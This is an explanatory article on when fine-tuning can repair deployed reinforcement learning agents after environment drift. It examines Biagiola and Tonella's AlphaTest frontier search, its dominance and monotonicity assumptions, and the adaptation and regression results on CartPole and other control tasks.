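# When Fine-Tuning Cannot Repair a Deployed Learning System

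## What is self-repair in a deployed learning system, and what would count as its limit?

A deployed learning system is a trained model that does a job outside the laboratory, such as choosing the artwork that a film service shows to each viewer or picking objects out of a warehouse bin. If its environment changes after training, its performance can fall below what its operator requires. Self-repair means that the system regains the required performance through further training in the field, without an engineer rewriting it. Software engineers call this self-healing, and Haj Yahmed, Bouchoucha and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to systems that learn by trial and error in *An Intentional Forgetting-Driven Self-Healing Method For Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems*. In *Testing the Plasticity of Reinforcement Learning Based Systems*, Biagiola and Tonella (2022) had already measured a boundary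 beyond which a fixed amount of further training usually failed to repair such systems. Repair can fail for several reasons, and only some of them are limits on what further training can do.

### Reinforcement learning

Both studies concern reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns from rewards instead of labelled examples. At each time step, the agent receives a state, which describes its situation, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward. The agent's policy, π(a|s), gives the probability that it picks action a in state s. The return is the total reward over an episode, and training searches for a policy with a high expected return. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto define the value of a state under a policy as the expected return from that state onward when the agent follows that policy.

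CartPole, a standard test task of this kind, simulates a cart with a pole hinged on top. The state consists of four numbers: the cart's position, its velocity, the pole's angle and the speed of the pole's tip. The agent can push the cart left or right with a fixed force, and it earns one point for every time step that the pole stays up. In Biagiola and Tonella's version, an episode ends when the pole tilts more than 15 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed. An agent solves the task if it averages at least 475 points over 100 test episodes. Haj Yahmed and colleagues ended episodes at 200 steps and set the threshold at 195, so CartPole scores from the two studies are not directly comparable. The pole's length, 0.5 by default, is an environment parameter, a number that fixes how the environment behaves. It is not part of the state, so the agent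 cannot observe it directly.

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy or the value estimates from which the policy follows. Training makes many small changes to the network's weights, the adjustable numbers on its internal connections. Three training algorithms recur in the experiments. Deep Q-Network (DQN) estimates the return from each action and takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from a share of random moves. It learns from a replay memory, a store of past states, actions and rewards. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy directly, in steps of limited size, and keeps no replay memory. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) trains a policy and value estimates together, with a bonus for randomness in the choice of actions, and keeps a replay memory as DQN does.

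### Drift and the possible responses

If the pole on a deployed cart grows longer, the same push produces a different motion, and an agent trained on the short pole begins to drop it. Drift is a change in the environment after training that lowers performance. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) formally defines it as a change in the probabilities of the next state or in the rewards. A longer pole changes the probabilities but not the rewards. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) separates virtual drift, in which the agent meets new observations but the best action for each old one stays the same, from real drift, in which the best action for the same observation changes. The growing pole is real drift, since a short pole and a long one can need different pushes when all four state variables are the same.

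Fine-tuning starts from the deployed weights and continues training on the long pole; both central studies call this continual learning. Retraining from scratch trains the same design on the long pole, starting from new random weights. Redesign changes something that training leaves fixed, such as the inputs (adding a sensor for the pole's length), the outputs (allowing pushes of varying strength), the network, the learning algorithm or the task specification.

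The definition of fine-tuning leaves several choices open. Biagiola and Tonella restored the old replay memory for DQN and SAC. They started DQN at the low rate of random moves it had reached by the end of its first training, usually around 0.01, and tightened PPO's limit on policy change to 0.08, below the usual 0.1 to 0.3. These settings protect what the agent already does well. To check them, Biagiola and Tonella fine-tuned each agent ten times on the unchanged environment, and every run matched the original score. This shows that the settings are harmless when nothing has changed, but not whether such cautious settings suit a large change, for which an agent may need to explore.

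Keeping the old replay memory also has a drawback, because its entries record how the short pole moved. *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (Maity, Modak and Toso, 2026) studies the same trade-off in a simpler setting, where the learner estimates the environment's rewards and transition probabilities directly. Discarding all the old observations wastes those that are still accurate, while pooling them all biases the estimates of whatever has changed. For each state and action separately, the algorithm adds data from older deployments one at a time for as long as the data are consistent.

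### The repair loop

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) observe in *Position* that most deployed reinforcement learning systems stop learning at deployment and resume only when their performance degrades, which the paper calls train-then-fix. They argue that agents should keep learning throughout deployment. A repair loop automates the fix but still leaves the system unchanged between repairs.

The loop starts with monitoring. The operator chooses a required performance in advance, and the system registers a failure when the average return falls below it. For a changed CartPole, Biagiola and Tonella required 380 points, which is 475 less a tolerance of 20%. The alarm gives little information about the cause because DQN, PPO and SAC build no explicit model of the environment. Evidence of drift has to be inferred from the states and rewards.

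Fine-tuning then runs until the agent meets the requirement or exhausts its training budget, the number of steps or episodes the operator allows before declaring the attempt a failure. Biagiola and Tonella set the budget at half the steps of the original training. Haj Yahmed and colleagues report a successful repair in MountainCar, a task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They raised gravity from 0.0025 to 0.004 and the engine's force from 0.001 to 0.0012. A trained DQN agent could no longer reach the required average of −132. After 236 episodes of fine-tuning, which took 436 seconds, it averaged −123.7.

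The next step is to verify the repaired agent before it takes over. In a simulator, this means running a batch of test episodes. For live systems, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends offline tests, then a shadow phase that compares the new policy with the one in production, and then a canary release, a limited rollout that the operator reverses if results fall below strict thresholds. A policy can pass the shadow phase and still fail the canary release, because its actions then affect the data that follow. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that under drift, conditions may keep shifting during the comparison, and the drift may have corrupted the new version's training.

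If the agent passes, it returns to service and monitoring continues. If it fails, the operator can try again or escalate. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) proposes a rule for this choice, tested on prediction models with streaming data. The controller uses a small number of fresh labels to compute an upper bound on the current risk. While the bound stays below a threshold, the controller permits lightweight adaptation. Above the threshold, the model abstains or hands the case over, and the controller moves on to rollback or retraining. Rollback, the return to an earlier version, is an incomplete remedy. In the drift experiments of *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), which concern upgrades to embodied agents, 79.6% of rollback attempts succeeded, and task success recovered only partly afterwards. Rollback can undo a harmful repair, but the original drift remains. In the growing-pole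 example, it would restore the same weights that had dropped the pole.

### Four explanations of a failed repair

In Biagiola and Tonella's experiments, none of the three algorithms adapted to a pole length of 4.0, eight times the original. A failure like this could have four explanations, and each requires a different control experiment.

| Explanation | Control experiment | Result that supports it |
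|---|---|---|
| The training budget was too small | Continue the same fine-tuning runs for many more steps | The runs reach 380 points |
| The old weights were a bad start | Train the same design from fresh random weights, with as many steps as the fine-tuned runs | The fresh runs reach 380 and the fine-tuned runs do not |
| Only a redesigned system would succeed | Train a changed design, for instance one with the pole's length as an input | The changed design reaches 380; the old design fails from old and fresh weights alike |
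| No policy could succeed | Search for any working controller, using full knowledge of the mechanics | The search fails, and a proof shows that no choice of pushes reaches 380 |

Fine-tuning sometimes fails because its budget is too small. Biagiola and Tonella doubled the fine-tuning budget of the weakest algorithm in each of four tasks, to the full length of the original training. The share of the examined environments in which fine-tuning usually succeeded then grew by about 35% on average.

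A fresh DQN agent may outperform a fine-tuned one for reasons other than the fine-tuned agent's old weights. The fresh agent starts with almost entirely random moves and an empty replay memory, while the fine-tuned agent starts with hardly any random moves and a memory full of short-pole experience. The old weights may be the cause, since researchers have found that trained networks can lose some of their ability to learn, an effect called loss of plasticity. But the exploration schedule or the stale memory could equally be the cause. Runs that combine the old weights with a fresh exploration schedule and an empty memory would separate these causes. The training budgets must also match, since a full training run from scratch has twice as many steps as Biagiola and Tonella's standard fine-tuning run.

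Haj Yahmed and colleagues tested a method between fine-tuning and retraining from scratch, in which they reset the least active neurons to small random weights and then fine-tuned the whole network. With the same maximum number of episodes, 55% of agent-environment pairs recovered, compared with 39% under ordinary fine-tuning. About 41% recovered under neither method, and the researchers concluded that some drifts still require retraining from scratch or a redesign. However, they did not train any agent from scratch on a drifted environment or test a redesigned one. Their conclusion also leaves out the possibility that more episodes would have been enough, or that some of the environments had no solution.

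An environment is infeasible if no policy can meet the requirement in it. A single working controller proves that an environment is feasible, even if an engineer derived it by hand from the equations of motion, but a hundred failed searches do not prove that it is infeasible. It is hard to judge by intuition whether a longer pole makes the task infeasible, because the pole tips over more slowly but the cart must travel farther to get back underneath it, and the track is short. Feasibility also depends on the requirement. If no policy can reach 380 points in an environment but one can reach 300, the operator's remedy is to change the task specification.

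These explanations can overlap. If fine-tuning succeeds only with ten times the original budget, while a fresh agent succeeds within the original budget, then the budget was too small for fine-tuning and the old weights were also a bad starting point. For the operator, the two options then differ only in how much training they need.

### What a failed run establishes

Let S(E, T, r, k) be the statement that fine-tuning succeeds in environment E with budget T, recipe r and random seed k, which determines the random events in a run. A failed experiment shows that S is false for one budget, one recipe and a few seeds. The claim that no amount of fine-tuning could succeed means that S is false for every T and, in its strongest form, for every r and k as well. Any finite number of failures would leave this claim unproven, though a single success would refute it.

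An agent that can adapt may still fail every run by chance. If each run has probability p of success, three runs all fail with probability (1 − p)³, which is 34% when p is 0.3. Biagiola and Tonella used three runs for each training environment and classed an environment as a failure when no more than half of the runs succeeded. One success in three therefore counts as a failure to adapt, even though the agent adapted once with the same recipe and budget. Their threshold suits an operator who wants repairs that usually work, but it does not test whether repair is possible.

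If fine-tuning still fails with longer runs and more seeds, the strong claim that it would fail at any training budget becomes more plausible, particularly when the average return has stopped rising. Proving that claim requires an argument that covers every budget. One such argument is a proof that no adequate policy exists, since a system cannot learn a policy that does not exist. A proof that no setting of the network's weights yields an adequate policy would also be enough, and it would suggest redesigning the network. If training from fresh weights succeeded, that would show only that the old weights were a worse starting point at that budget, and a longer run from them might still succeed.

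### Failing to adapt and forgetting

After a repair, an agent can balance the new, long pole but fail to balance the original, short one. This loss of required performance in the original environment after adapting to a new one is called regression. Machine learning researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting. Detecting regression requires tests in the original environment, separate from the tests in the changed environment that show whether the agent adapted.

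Biagiola and Tonella tested for regression only in agents that had adapted, and they set a stricter standard than for adaptation. Agents had to score 450 on the original CartPole, about 5% below 475, so a score of 400 counts as a success on a changed pole but a regression on the original. DQN agents that had adapted to poles between about 1.2 and 1.76 long, with little friction on the cart, usually failed this regression test. More fine-tuning, a remedy for failure to adapt, can also make regression worse. When Biagiola and Tonella doubled the fine-tuning budget, the share of adaptable environments in which the agent usually kept its old performance fell by about 10% on average.

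Forgetting can contribute to a failure to adapt, and Haj Yahmed and colleagues list it among the causes of slow and unsuccessful repairs. The original and drifted environments share many states, so fine-tuning that overwrites old skills may destroy some that the agent still needs. If the short pole comes back, an operator can undo the forgetting at once by loading a saved copy of the old weights, but no such copy exists for a long pole that the agent never learned to balance.

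## How can the boundary of adaptation be measured before deployment?

An engineer with a simulator can change an environment parameter, fine-tune the agent in the changed environment and see whether it recovers. Repeating this for every combination of values soon takes too much computation. With 100 values for each of two parameters and three runs per combination, the engineer would need 30,000 training runs. Biagiola and Tonella's tool, AlphaTest, concentrates its runs near the adaptation frontier, the boundary in parameter space between environments where fine-tuning usually succeeds and those where it usually fails. It uses these runs to estimate how much of the parameter space the agent can adapt to.

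### Inputs and the success rule

The engineer gives AlphaTest a trained agent, the original environment and a list of parameters to vary. Each parameter has a default value and a range that extends from it in the direction that makes the task harder. For example, a heavier cart makes CartPole harder because the agent still pushes with the same force. If changing a parameter in either direction makes the task harder, the engineer runs the tool once for each direction.

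The engineer also sets the two tolerances. Biagiola and Tonella used 20% for adaptation and 5% for regression in all four of their tasks: CartPole, MountainCar, Pendulum (swinging up a hinged rod and keeping it upright) and Acrobot (swinging the end of a two-link arm up to a given height). The engineer can replace these percentages with other conditions, such as a safety limit that the agent must never break.

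AlphaTest fine-tunes the agent several times in each changed environment, using a different random seed each time. The adaptation probability is the share of these runs that reach the required performance, and the agent counts as adapted if this share is above 0.5. The tool tests the agent for 20 episodes after every fifth of the training budget and stops the run at the first pass. A run therefore succeeds if the agent meets the requirement at any one of the five checks, even if further training would have made the agent worse.

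If an agent counts as adapted, its regression probability is the share of its successful copies that no longer perform well enough in the original environment.

Three runs give only a rough estimate. Suppose fine-tuning succeeds 30% of the time in some environment. At least two of three runs then succeed with probability 3(0.3)²(0.7) + (0.3)³ = 0.216, so the tool wrongly counts the agent as adapted in about 22% of cases. Requiring at least three successes in five runs lowers this error rate to 16%.

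### The search for frontier pairs

A frontier pair consists of two nearly identical environments, one on each side of the adaptation frontier. To decide whether two environments are close enough, AlphaTest computes the average relative change in their parameters:

dist(E, E′) = (1/n) · Σᵢ |pᵢ − p′ᵢ| / ((|pᵢ| + |p′ᵢ|) / 2)

Here n is the number of parameters, and pᵢ and p′ᵢ are the values of parameter i in the two environments. A successful and a failing environment form a frontier pair if their distance is at most ε, a threshold the engineer chooses. Biagiola and Tonella give 0.05, an average change of 5%, as an example of a small threshold.

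AlphaTest begins its search by finding a multiplier for each parameter. It repeatedly doubles the parameter, or halves it if smaller values are harder, until the original agent fails without any fine-tuning. The multiplier is the failing value divided by the default. AlphaTest skips fine-tuning at this stage because running an agent takes much less computation than training it, and a rough estimate of which changes are challenging is enough.

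Biagiola and Tonella illustrate the procedure with a CartPole example that varies the mass of the cart, 1.0 by default, and the mass of the pole, 0.1 by default. The outcomes are invented to explain the algorithm. The original agent first fails at a cart mass of 2.0 and a pole mass of 0.4, so the multipliers are 2 and 4. Repeated multiplication up to the limits of the ranges gives cart masses of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 10 and pole masses of 0.1, 0.4, 1.6 and 4.0. These values make 20 combinations, or 19 candidates without the original environment.

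Exponential search then draws candidates at random and fine-tunes the agent on each until it finds one the agent cannot adapt to. The search is called exponential because the candidates' values grow by a constant factor. In the example, the agent fails all three runs with a cart mass of 10.0 and a pole mass of 4.0, or (10.0, 4.0) for short.

Binary search starts from this failing environment and the original one, (1.0, 0.1). It takes one of the two at random, picks one parameter at random and sets that parameter halfway between its values in the two environments. If the agent adapts to the new environment, that environment replaces the successful one. Otherwise, it replaces the failing one. In the example, the tool takes (10.0, 4.0) and changes the cart mass to 5.5. The agent adapts to (5.5, 4.0) in one run of three, which counts as a failure. The distance from (5.5, 4.0) to the original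 environment is 1.64, well above the example's threshold of 0.5, so the search continues. The tool next halves the gap in pole mass, which gives (5.5, 2.05), and the agent adapts in two runs of three. The distance between (5.5, 4.0) and (5.5, 2.05) is

½ · (0 + 1.95 / 3.025) = 0.32,

so the two environments form a frontier pair. AlphaTest then returns to the remaining candidates and repeats both searches until it has dealt with all of them.

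Binary search saves many runs. If only the pole's length varies, from 0.5 to 4.0, and the frontier lies near 2, locating it within 5% takes six runs with binary search, compared with about 35 if the tested lengths are evenly spaced.

The distance formula can make a pair look closer than it is because it averages the differences across parameters. In the example, the pole masses differ by 64% and the cart masses are equal, so the average is 32%. With four parameters, a 20% change in one would satisfy a 5% threshold if the other three stay the same. A parameter whose default is zero, such as the friction on the cart, needs special treatment, because doubling zero gives zero and the relative change from zero to any positive value is always 2.

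### From frontier pairs to volumes

AlphaTest turns the scattered points from the search into a map. It divides the parameter ranges into a grid, usually with 100 steps per parameter, and enters each adaptation probability in the nearest cell. If several environments fall into one cell, it enters the mean of their probabilities. It then fills every empty cell that touches a filled one with the mean of its filled neighbours, and repeats this until the grid is complete. For example, an empty cell whose only filled neighbours hold 2/3 and 1/3 receives 0.5, which counts as a failure because the rule requires more than half.

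The adaptation volume is the fraction of cells with an adaptation probability above 0.5. The anti-regression volume is the fraction of those adaptable cells in which the regression probability is at most 0.5. Because each agent's anti-regression volume covers only its own adaptable cells, the values are not directly comparable between agents. An agent that adapts only to slight changes may forget little because those changes require little learning.

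The adaptation volume also depends on the parameter ranges. If an agent adapts to pole lengths between 0.5 and 2.0, its volume is 43% on a range from 0.5 to 4.0 and 20% on a range from 0.5 to 8.0. For parameters where larger values were harder, Biagiola and Tonella ended each range at four times the value at which the original agent first failed. This gave different algorithms different ranges, so they compared them on the smallest one. Every cell has the same weight, however likely the deployed system is to meet that environment.

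A complete map can require very few training runs. For PPO in CartPole with two varying parameters, AlphaTest examined 46 environments on average and fine-tuned the agent in only 18 of them. It inferred the results for the other 28, and interpolation filled most of the 10,000 cells. Doubling the number of grid steps per parameter changed the adaptation volume by only about 5% on average, and halving the number changed it by about 10%.

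More runs per environment made the adaptation volume more stable. When Biagiola and Tonella raised the number of runs from three to five, the volume's standard error fell by 48% on average, while the search time rose by 71%. They calculated the standard error by dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of runs, so the extra runs would have lowered it by 23% even if the standard deviation had stayed the same. The standard deviation also fell, by about a third.

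A failing cell can still be a feasible environment. For example, all three algorithms failed at a pole length of 4.0, but in *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (2023), agents trained on poles of length 1, 4 and 6 averaged more than 400 points over 301 lengths between 0.1 and 10. Agents that were not given the length also reached this average, but they needed more than 600,000 training steps, compared with fewer than 100,000 for three designs that were given it. This result makes it likely that an agent can balance a pole of length 4.0, although an average over many lengths can hide failures at some of them, and the two studies' set-ups were not identical.

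*Contextualize Me* (2022) describes how to estimate achievable performance by training a separate agent in each environment and using its score as a reference. Adding these scores to an AlphaTest map would show where fine-tuning falls short of training from scratch.

### Dominance analysis

AlphaTest avoids many training runs by comparing each new environment with those it has already examined. One environment dominates another if it is at least as hard in every parameter and harder in at least one. The tool relies on the assumption that if the agent fails to adapt to one environment, it will also fail in any environment that dominates that one, and that if it succeeds, it will also adapt to any environment that the first one dominates.

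In the CartPole example, the agent adapts to (4.0, 1.6) in all three runs. AlphaTest therefore assumes that the agent would also adapt to (2.0, 0.3), where both masses are smaller, and assigns it the same adaptation probability of 1.0 without any training. An environment with a heavier cart and a lighter pole, such as (8.0, 0.4), neither dominates (4.0, 1.6) nor is dominated by it, so AlphaTest has to train the agent there unless it can infer the outcome from another result.

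Between 43% and 95% of the search points in Biagiola and Tonella's experiments were inferred in this way. The share was lowest for DQN in CartPole with two parameters and highest for DQN in Pendulum with three. In that Pendulum setting, AlphaTest examined 1,916 environments on average and trained the agent in only 94. They estimate that the searches would have needed about 250% more computing time on average without dominance analysis.

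### Does a larger change always make adaptation harder?

Dominance analysis gives correct results only if moving a parameter further in the hard direction never makes adaptation easier, a condition called monotonicity. Biagiola and Tonella state this assumption, and Haj Yahmed and colleagues similarly write that "the greater the drift, the lower the performance". Biagiola and Tonella used the average duration of a run to calculate the time saved. They did not train agents in the skipped environments, so they did not measure how often the inferences were wrong.

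Experiments on agents that received no fine-tuning support the assumption of monotonicity for some parameters. In *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2024), CartPole policies transferred less well between poles of very different lengths. The pattern in *Contextualize Me* is more complicated. A SAC agent trained in the default Pendulum environment did badly when the pendulum was much shorter or much longer. AlphaTest can handle this case with two separate searches if the engineer knows about both directions. The same agent struggled when the limit on the pendulum's speed was below 0.7 times its default, but the difficulty dropped abruptly above that point. This sudden change does not violate monotonicity, and binary search can locate it easily.

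*ModelicaGym* (2019) reports a possible counterexample. It trained cart-pole agents with five different ratios of cart mass to pole mass. The agents learned in most cases, whether the cart or the pole was heavier, but when the masses were equal, their episodes levelled off at 9 to 10 steps. The paper suggests that this system may be too unstable to balance within the given constraints. But the usual equations of motion change smoothly as the masses change, even where they are equal, so a problem in training is at least as plausible. The agents also started from scratch, and fine-tuning could give a different pattern.

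The evidence that regression is not monotonic is stronger. On the map, the moderately lengthened poles that caused DQN agents to forget the original CartPole were surrounded by environments in which adaptation caused no such loss. Yet when AlphaTest infers success in an easier environment, it copies the regression probability along with the adaptation probability. An agent that can adapt to a long pole and still balance the original one may lose that ability when it adapts to a medium pole. The anti-regression volume therefore depends on an assumption that the tool's own maps contradict.

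If adaptation also had islands, AlphaTest could miss them. After a success in a hard environment, it would mark an easier one as solved even if the agent could not adapt there, making the adaptation volume too large. After a failure in a mild environment, it would mark harder ones as failures even if the agent could adapt to some of them, making the volume too small. Chance errors spread in the same way. An environment in which fine-tuning succeeds 70% of the time still fails the three-run test 22% of the time, and AlphaTest then marks all untested harder environments as failures.

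An engineer can test the assumption by fine-tuning the agent in a random sample of the inferred environments. If 30 inferences all prove correct, an error rate of 10% or more is unlikely, because a map with that many errors would produce an error-free sample only about 4% of the time. At three runs per environment, this check takes 90 runs, more than the roughly 54 that AlphaTest used for the whole PPO search in CartPole. The check is easier to justify for larger searches, which also contain more inferences.

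### Comparison with random search

Biagiola and Tonella compared AlphaTest with a simple random search, which picks an environment at random, fine-tunes the agent in it, then does the same in neighbouring environments at distance ε. An environment with two parameters has four neighbours, one on each side for each parameter. If the agent adapts in the first environment and fails in a neighbour, or the reverse, the two environments form a frontier pair. Biagiola and Tonella examined similar numbers of environments with both methods and repeated each search five times.

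AlphaTest found more frontier pairs than random search in 11 of the 12 combinations of algorithm and task, and each of these differences was statistically significant and large. For PPO in MountainCar, for example, AlphaTest found 15.0 pairs on average and random search found 4.0. The exception was DQN in CartPole, where AlphaTest found 5.8 pairs and random search found 6.6.

The number of environments examined hides a difference in training cost. Random search fine-tuned the agent in every environment, while AlphaTest's total includes those it inferred. Subtracting the inferred ones gives the following averages for six of the combinations:

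| Algorithm and task | AlphaTest: environments with fine-tuning | AlphaTest: frontier pairs | Random search: environments with fine-tuning | Random search: frontier pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, MountainCar | 30 | 15.0 | 126 | 4.0 |
| DQN, MountainCar | 40 | 50.4 | 396 | 8.0 |
| SAC, Pendulum | 18 | 8.0 | 103 | 0.4 |
| PPO, Acrobot | 38 | 19.0 | 179 | 1.2 |
| PPO, CartPole | 18 | 5.6 | 55 | 0.8 |
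| DQN, CartPole | 28 | 5.8 | 56 | 6.6 |

AlphaTest therefore used far less training than it appears to in the published comparison. Even for DQN in CartPole, the exception where random search found slightly more pairs, AlphaTest fine-tuned the agent in half as many environments. Biagiola and Tonella do not explain this exception. The size of DQN's adaptable region does not seem to explain it either. A larger region would make the frontier easier to hit at random, but PPO's region in CartPole was slightly larger than DQN's, and random search found only 0.8 pairs for PPO.

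AlphaTest's pairs are less reliable than those from random search, which confirmed both members of every pair by training. For DQN in MountainCar, AlphaTest found more pairs than the number of environments in which it fine-tuned the agent. Each binary search ends on an environment that no earlier search has examined, so at least ten of the 50.4 pairs must include an environment whose result AlphaTest inferred without fine-tuning. These pairs are correct only if the monotonicity assumption holds near the frontier.

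A good map also needs pairs spread along the whole frontier. Biagiola and Tonella measured spread as the average distance from each pair to the pair farthest from it. AlphaTest's pairs were significantly more spread out for PPO and SAC in CartPole and for the algorithms in Acrobot. In Pendulum and MountainCar, most pairs from both methods lay close together near the original environment, and their spread did not differ significantly.

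### Discrete parameters and many dimensions

Binary search needs parameters that can take any value within a range. If a parameter counts the obstacles on a road, no environment lies between three obstacles and four, and the search may never reach the threshold ε. Other parameters have no order of difficulty. A later study, *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023), tested an agent that parks a car in one of 20 numbered spaces while other cars occupy some of the rest. A higher number does not make a space harder to reach, so neither binary search nor dominance analysis would work on this parameter.

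Indago, the tool in the later study, can handle such choices. It trains a classifier on the successes and failures recorded during the agent's original training, and uses it to predict which new configurations will make the agent fail. It then runs the agent only in the configurations with the highest predicted chance of failure. Indago finds weaknesses in the trained agent but does not resume training, so it cannot show whether the agent would adapt.

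AlphaTest also needs much more computation as the number of parameters grows. At 100 steps per parameter, a grid has 10,000 cells for two parameters, a million for three and 100 million for four. Biagiola and Tonella used 50 steps per parameter when there were four, which still leaves 6.25 million cells. The search also takes longer. For DQN in CartPole, one search took 1.8 hours with two parameters, 7 hours with three and 21 hours with four, while the original training took about two minutes.

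For a system that is slow to train, searching over even two parameters may take too long. Testing one environment with three fine-tuning runs, each at half the original budget, can take as much computation as one and a half full training runs. The 18 environments that PPO needed in CartPole could therefore take as much as 27 full training runs, although runs that succeed early take less. If the original training took a week, the search could take up to 27 weeks of computing time, but the engineer could finish sooner by running the jobs in parallel.

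When there are many parameters, Biagiola and Tonella recommend studying two at a time. They ranked the parameters by how far the original agent's performance dropped at the first failure, and started with the two that caused the largest drops. In CartPole, these were the pole's length and the friction on the cart. A map of two parameters keeps the others at their defaults, so this one cannot show whether a longer pole becomes unmanageable when it is also heavier.

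With three or more parameters, AlphaTest projects the frontier pairs onto two dimensions, groups nearby pairs into clusters and trains a decision tree to describe the clusters. For PPO in CartPole with three parameters, the tree separated six clusters by pole mass and friction without using length. The two-parameter maps show that length limits adaptation more than friction does, so its absence from the tree does not mean it is unimportant. The tree was trained to distinguish the clusters from each other, not successful environments from failing ones.

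## Where did Biagiola and Tonella find the boundary, and what does it depend on?

Biagiola and Tonella mapped the adaptation frontier for PPO, SAC and DQN agents in CartPole, Pendulum, MountainCar and Acrobot. On the CartPole maps with two varying parameters, the region where fine-tuning usually succeeded covered 29% of the area for PPO, 27% for DQN and 12% for SAC. In the other three tasks, no agent adapted in more than about 5% of the area. These figures depend on the agents, the parameter ranges, the training budget and the fine-tuning settings.

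### The experiments

Biagiola and Tonella first trained one agent for each algorithm in each task. All three CartPole agents averaged the maximum of 500 points, and the MountainCar and Acrobot agents also beat the official thresholds for their tasks. Pendulum has no official threshold, so they used SAC's average score as the target for PPO and DQN. Each of these runs took less than four minutes.

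The searches then varied two, three or four parameters, beginning with those that hurt the original agents most:

| Task | Two parameters | Third parameter | Fourth parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | pole length, friction on the cart | pole mass | cart mass |
| Pendulum | length of a simulated time step, pendulum length | pendulum mass | none |
| MountainCar | engine force, gravity | speed required at the goal | none |
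| Acrobot | length of the first link, position of its centre of mass | mass of the second link | mass of the first link |

This makes ten combinations of task and number of parameters. With three algorithms and five repetitions of each search, there were 150 searches. Each used three fine-tuning runs per environment and half the original training budget.

All five repetitions started from the same trained agent. They show how much the map varies with randomness in the search and in fine-tuning, but not how much it would vary between PPO agents trained with different random seeds. Any ranking of the three algorithms therefore compares only one agent per algorithm in each task.

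### Adaptation volumes

The table gives the average results with two varying parameters. In each cell, the adaptation volume comes first and the anti-regression volume second.

| Task | PPO | DQN | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.29 / 0.95 | 0.27 / 0.76 | 0.12 / 0.86 |
| Pendulum | 0.030 / 0.80 | 0.014 / 0.88 | 0.050 / 0.85 |
| MountainCar | 0.010 / 0.55 | 0.004 / 0.80 | 0.002 / 0.82 |
| Acrobot | 0.010 / 1.00 | 0.009 / 1.00 | 0.009 / 0.93 |

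PPO had the largest adaptation volume in every task except Pendulum, where SAC had the largest, and both results held when more parameters varied. Biagiola and Tonella caution that four tasks are too few to call PPO superior in general. Some of the gaps are also tiny. The three Acrobot volumes are practically equal, and in CartPole PPO led DQN by only 0.02, while the standard deviation of PPO's volume across the five searches was about 0.09, or 30% of its mean.

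The agents also differed in the actions they could take. The SAC software supports only continuous actions, so the SAC agent could push the CartPole cart with any force up to the maximum, while PPO and DQN always pushed at full strength. In Pendulum, PPO and DQN could only apply the maximum torque in one direction or the other. SAC's lead there may come mainly from its finer control of the torque rather than from how it learns. Changing an agent's outputs is a form of redesign, so the comparison mixes the effect of the algorithm with the effect of the design.

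### How the ranges affect the volumes

The shared CartPole map covers pole lengths from 0.5 to 4.0. Each agent's own range ended at four times the length at which it first failed, so at least one of the original agents must have first failed at 1.0, twice the default length.

Biagiola and Tonella also calculated the volumes using each agent's own ranges. PPO's CartPole volume fell from 0.29 to 0.14 and SAC's from 0.12 to 0.067, while DQN's hardly changed, at 0.28. The fine-tuning runs were the same, so the change in ranges alone moved DQN into first place. Using each agent's own ranges puts robust agents at a disadvantage. An agent that can handle large changes before it needs fine-tuning gets a wider range, so an adaptable region of the same size fills a smaller part of its map.

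Shared ranges solve this problem within a task but not between tasks. Suppose an agent first fails when a parameter doubles, and fine-tuning lets it adapt exactly that far. The range runs from the default to eight times the default, so the agent adapts over (2 − 1)/(8 − 1) = 14% of it. Now suppose smaller values are harder, and the agent first fails when the parameter halves. The range runs down to one eighth of the default, so adapting to the same twofold change covers (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.125) = 57% of it. The volumes of 0.29 in CartPole and 0.010 in MountainCar therefore do not show that CartPole agents are 29 times as adaptable.

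Adding parameters also shrinks the volume. With the same agent and fine-tuning settings, PPO's CartPole volume fell from 0.29 with two parameters to 0.050 with three and 0.014 with four. Much of this decline is geometric. An agent that adapts over half the range of each parameter, independently of the others, has a volume of 25% with two parameters, 12.5% with three and about 6% with four. DQN's decline is harder to explain. Its volume fell from 0.035 to 0.0004 when the cart's mass became the fourth parameter, a factor of almost 90, compared with less than 4 for PPO. Yet without fine-tuning, changing the cart's mass had reduced the original agents' performance less than changing any of the other three parameters.

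### The CartPole heatmap

The heatmaps for CartPole plot adaptation probability against the pole's length and the friction on the cart, which ranges from 0 to 51.2. A yellow line marks the frontier between high and low probabilities. With no friction, the DQN agent adapted to poles up to a length of 2.32, more than four times the default of 0.5. None of the agents adapted to a length of 4.0.

The method is not precise enough to justify the second decimal in 2.32. With a distance threshold of 5%, the two environments in a frontier pair can have the same friction and differ in length by about 10%, which is more than 0.2 at this point on the map. The position of the line also depends on three runs per environment and on interpolation.

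All three agents adapted at the highest friction on the map with at least some of the shorter poles, so the experiment gives no upper limit on the friction that fine-tuning can handle.

A longer pole and more friction are harder to handle together. When friction was between about 12 and 25, DQN's frontier lay at lengths just above 1.2, about half the length it reached without friction. This is why DQN's volume is only 27% even though its frontier at zero friction lies 52% of the way along the length axis. PPO was still well inside its adaptable region at a length of 1.2 with the same friction. An operator who expects a very long pole on a smooth track would do better with DQN, while one who expects a moderately longer pole and a worn track would do better with PPO. Their volumes, 27% and 29%, are too close to show this difference.

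The published heatmaps also appear to contradict the table. Biagiola and Tonella write that DQN's green area is larger than PPO's, but PPO has the larger average volume in the table. If each heatmap comes from a single search, the large variation in PPO's results could explain the difference.

### Adaptation and regression in MountainCar

The PPO agent had the largest adaptation volume in MountainCar and forgot the most. In 45% of its adaptable region, the agent usually failed in the original environment after adapting, compared with 20% for DQN and 18% for SAC. Biagiola and Tonella describe this as a trade-off in which agents that adapt to more environments lose more of their old ability.

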